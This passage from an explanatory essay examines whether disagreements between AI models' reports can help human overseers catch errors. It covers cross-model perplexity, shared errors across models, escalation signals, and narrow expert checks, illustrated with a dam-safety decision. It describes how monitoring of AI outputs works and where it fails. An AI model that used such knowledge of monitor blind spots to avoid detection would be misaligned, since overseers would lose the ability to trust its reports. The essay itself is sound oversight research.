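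Planted conflicts can also be unrealistic. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI reviewers of scientific papers, warns that contradictions written by a model may not resemble genuine errors. A detector could find every altered number and still miss the conflicts models produce on their own. The tester can reduce this problem by adding real conflicts to the test as experts confirm them.

A test also needs enough rewordings to put a useful limit on the false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n rewordings, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true false-alarm rate is about 3/n. That limit is 6% after 50 rewordings, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. In the table above, reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raised precision from 27% to 65%, so a test with a few dozen rewordings is too small to show which of those detectors an overseer has.

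### Conflicts in which neither report is wrong

The second premise is true by definition when the conflicting claims are factual and refer to the same thing. It fails when the conflict is about values, such as how much flood risk to accept, or when the two reports interpret an underspecified question differently. Neither case is rare. In the search results that Cattan and colleagues studied, differing opinions or research outcomes were the most common type of genuine conflict.

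Vague categories cause a similar problem, which is visible in Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks*. The fact-checking company had five recent AI systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, search the web and rate claims that its users had submitted. The scale had five steps: "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" and "False". On 997 claims, the results were:

| Largest gap between any two verdicts | Share of claims |
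|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One step, such as "True" and "Mostly True" | 40% |
| Two or three steps | 20% |
| "True" and "False" | 3% |

The models disagreed on 63% of the claims by one standard and on 3% by another. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research gave the same verdict on only 49% of the claims. If every claim had exactly one correct verdict, at least one of them would be wrong on the other 51%, and their average error rate would be at least 25%. But nobody has defined exactly where "True" ends and "Mostly True" begins. Sonar used "Mostly True" for 28% of the claims and Gemini for only 7%, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about how to use the scale. Lenz Research had no answer key, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement was about the scale and how much was error.

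An overseer can filter out many such cases before paying an expert by asking each model what observation would show its claim was wrong. If the models name something measurable, such as the flow through the spillway, the engineer can measure it. If they agree on every possible observation and still recommend different things, the town has to decide. If they were answering different questions, the overseer can ask the intended question again.

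### When errors produce conflicts

Researchers have tested the third premise mainly with short answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (March 2026) measures how surprising one model's answer is to a second model. If the answer has T tokens and the second model gives the t-th token a probability of p_t, the *cross-model perplexity* is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

Cross-model perplexity is 2 for a two-token answer if the second model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 10 if it gives them 0.5 and 0.02. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen 2.5 7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the score is high and flags the error. A related measure, *cross-model entropy*, is the second model's average uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the first model wrote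 there.

The paper compared these measures with two others on multiple-choice questions (MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table gives the AUROC for predicting when the first model is wrong, averaged across pairs of small models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

| Questions | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Whether the two models' answers differ | Semantic entropy of the first model |
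|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA, without a passage | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Checking whether the models gave different answers did better than either probability measure on every set of questions. The gap was largest on GSM8K, where each solution contains written working and an error is hard to see in the probabilities of individual tokens. The probability measures take much less compute, because the second model doesn't have to write an answer. But for long reports, these results favour comparing what the models claim.

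The 0.90 on GSM8K is higher than an overseer can expect, because the second model was often much better than the first. In one pair, the second model was right 90% of the time and the first 24%. When the second model is nearly always right, disagreement with it usually means the first is wrong. An overseer who compares two equally capable models doesn't have that advantage. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, their accuracy differed by only one point, and cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85.

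The second model doesn't always need to be stronger, however. On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap between the two models made almost no difference to how well cross-model perplexity worked, and some of the best results came from models of similar size made by different companies. According to the paper, this is because models with different training make different confident mistakes.

### Errors that several models share

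If both models make the same mistake, there is no conflict to detect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that fits this problem well. It takes all the comparisons in which at least one model is wrong, and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose that two models answer 100 questions:

| Result | Questions |
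|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| One right, one wrong | 20 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 8 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 12 |

At least one model is wrong on 40 questions, and the models give the same wrong answer on 12 of those, so the measure is 30%. Comparing the answers would reveal a problem on the other 28 (70%).

Recent studies in very different subjects have found that models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172.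 Models that are all wrong on a yes-or-no question necessarily give the same answer, so free-text answers should produce fewer unanimous errors of this kind.

Asking one model repeatedly is no safer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers students had collected from older OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 attempted each case from GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, 50 times. It gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts for 77% of the cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. In a smaller check, Ding found that some of these confident errors recurred in Claude models more often than chance would explain.

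Correlation limits how much an overseer can gain from adding models. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n answers contain about as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unknown quantity. Thirty answers are then worth only 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.591, or 1.69.

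*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for correlations among people's errors. Part of the 0.77 probably has nothing to do with AI, since nearly every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

The Colombian results also give the third premise some support. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so nearly every mistake by the majority came with a dissent. But a panel of 15 also produces dissent on many questions that the majority gets right, and the votes don't show which dissents to believe. A larger panel therefore misses fewer errors but gives the expert more false alarms to check.

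None of these studies used long reports. A report can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two reports may share fewer exact errors. Reports also leave things out, and a false claim in one creates no conflict if the other doesn't cover the subject.

Two reports can share an error or omission, so an overseer should also have an expert check some reports that the detector did not flag. Suppose that 20 of 100 reports contain a serious error, that 60% of these errors produce a conflict with a second report, and that the detector finds 90% of the conflicts. It flags about 11 of the 20 faulty reports and misses 9. Suppose it also flags 8 of the 80 sound reports, through false alarms or because the second report is wrong. About 81 reports are then unflagged and 9 of them are faulty, so the absence of a flag lowers the risk of a serious error from 20% to 11%. The overseer can estimate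 that remaining risk only by checking some of the 81. A random sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one faulty report.

### Whether disagreement beats a simpler rule

Disagreement might predict errors only because models disagree about hard questions. If so, the overseer could skip the comparison and send the hardest-looking questions to the expert. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested this possibility in a related setting. A small model, Gemma 3 1B, answered each question ten times, and the semantic entropy of its answers determined whether the question went to a model about 12 times larger.

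They scored the signal against three targets:

- whether the small model was wrong and the large one right, so that escalating would help
- whether the small model was wrong
- whether the large model was right

On 250 GSM8K problems, disagreement, measured as semantic entropy, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. A control that estimated difficulty by counting the lines of calculation in the reference solution scored only 0.649. Sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when the same number were sent at random and 48.4% when the large model was always used. Disagreement therefore carried information beyond difficulty, at least for this pair of models.

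The same signal looked almost as good on a set of artificial arithmetic problems, but there the control matched it. Pishehvar and colleagues use this and other disappointments to warn of five mistakes:

| Mistake | What happened in the study | What an overseer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Not stating the target | On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.87 for finding the small model's errors but 0.73 for finding those the large model would fix | Whether flags should find all errors, or only those that an expert can correct |
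| Not controlling for difficulty | On arithmetic, the signal scored 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs, and a formula based on the number of digits and operations scored 0.84 and 0.83 | Whether conflicts find more errors than choosing the hardest-looking questions |
| Not checking the room for improvement | On arithmetic, perfect choices would have beaten always using the large model by only 2.1 percentage points | How much even a perfect detector could improve decisions |
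| Ignoring the cost of the signal | On GSM8K, ten answers from the small model made the system 39% more expensive than always using the large one | The cost of the second report, the comparison and the false alarms |
| Generalising from one dataset | A cheaper signal, based on similar past questions, predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.91 on arithmetic and 0.52 on GSM8K | Whether the detector still works in a new subject |

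Cost is less of a problem when the next step is a human expert. If the comparison costs c, an expert review costs γ, and the detector sends a share r of the cases to the expert, then comparing first is cheaper than reviewing everything when

c + rγ < γ

For two models, c is a large part of γ. But if a second report and a comparison cost 10 and an engineer's review costs 1,000, the average cost per report is 610 even when the detector flags 60% of the reports. The other four warnings apply in full. The difficulty control is the easiest to overlook, because a detector that only identified hard questions would still seem to find errors.

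### What an expert can still decide

Pishehvar and colleagues abandoned one set of questions about obscure people and things because in a trial both models got 72% of them wrong. The small model may well have been unsure of its answers, but passing the questions to the large model couldn't help when it didn't know either. Likewise, passing a disputed point to an expert who knows less about it than the models do couldn't help. This is the main objection to the fourth premise, and it becomes more serious as models improve.

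A narrow expert can often still rule something out. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say that the problem is not a heart disease. They show that such judgements are enough to estimate how accurate a model is on multiple-choice questions. For each question, the method picks one of the K options at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If q is the share of rejected options that the model had also avoided, then an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on those questions is

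accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A rejection is less informative than a correct answer, so at 70% accuracy an equally precise estimate takes nearly four times as many rejections as correct answers.

This estimates a model's average accuracy, so it could help an overseer decide which model to trust in general. It doesn't settle a particular conflict unless the expert happens to reject one of the disputed claims. Even then, the other claim may be wrong. An engineer might be sure that a spillway of that width can't pass 400 cubic metres a second, without knowing whether 250 is right. Ruling out the higher figure is still useful, because Report A's case for keeping the reservoir full depends on it.

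How much an expert can do also depends on what information the detector provides. If it only flags that two thirty-page reports conflict somewhere, the engineer has sixty pages to read. In an experiment by Semnani and colleagues, eight experienced Wikipedia editors looked for contradictions in two articles, one with CLAIRE and one with any other tools they liked. CLAIRE highlighted the doubtful claim, linked to the evidence against it and explained the apparent conflict. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. They also didn't test a version that only highlighted claims, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations.

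The best points to give an expert are therefore narrow ones that the expert can check without understanding the whole argument. An engineer can measure a spillway, and a programmer can run two programs on an input where their outputs differ. If the models can name a crux like this, the expert may be able to resolve a dispute whose details nobody on the town's side could follow. Some conflicts will have no such point. For instance, two models might disagree about how cracks spread in old concrete, based on calculations that the engineer can't assess.

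The town may still be able to act on a conflict that nobody can settle. In the earlier example, the dam's estimated chance of failing was 2% in Report A and 10% in Report B, and lowering the reservoir was worth the cost if that chance was above 5%. If the town has no reason to trust one model more than the other, it can take the average, 6%, and lower the reservoir. If it had read only Report A, it would have kept the reservoir full.
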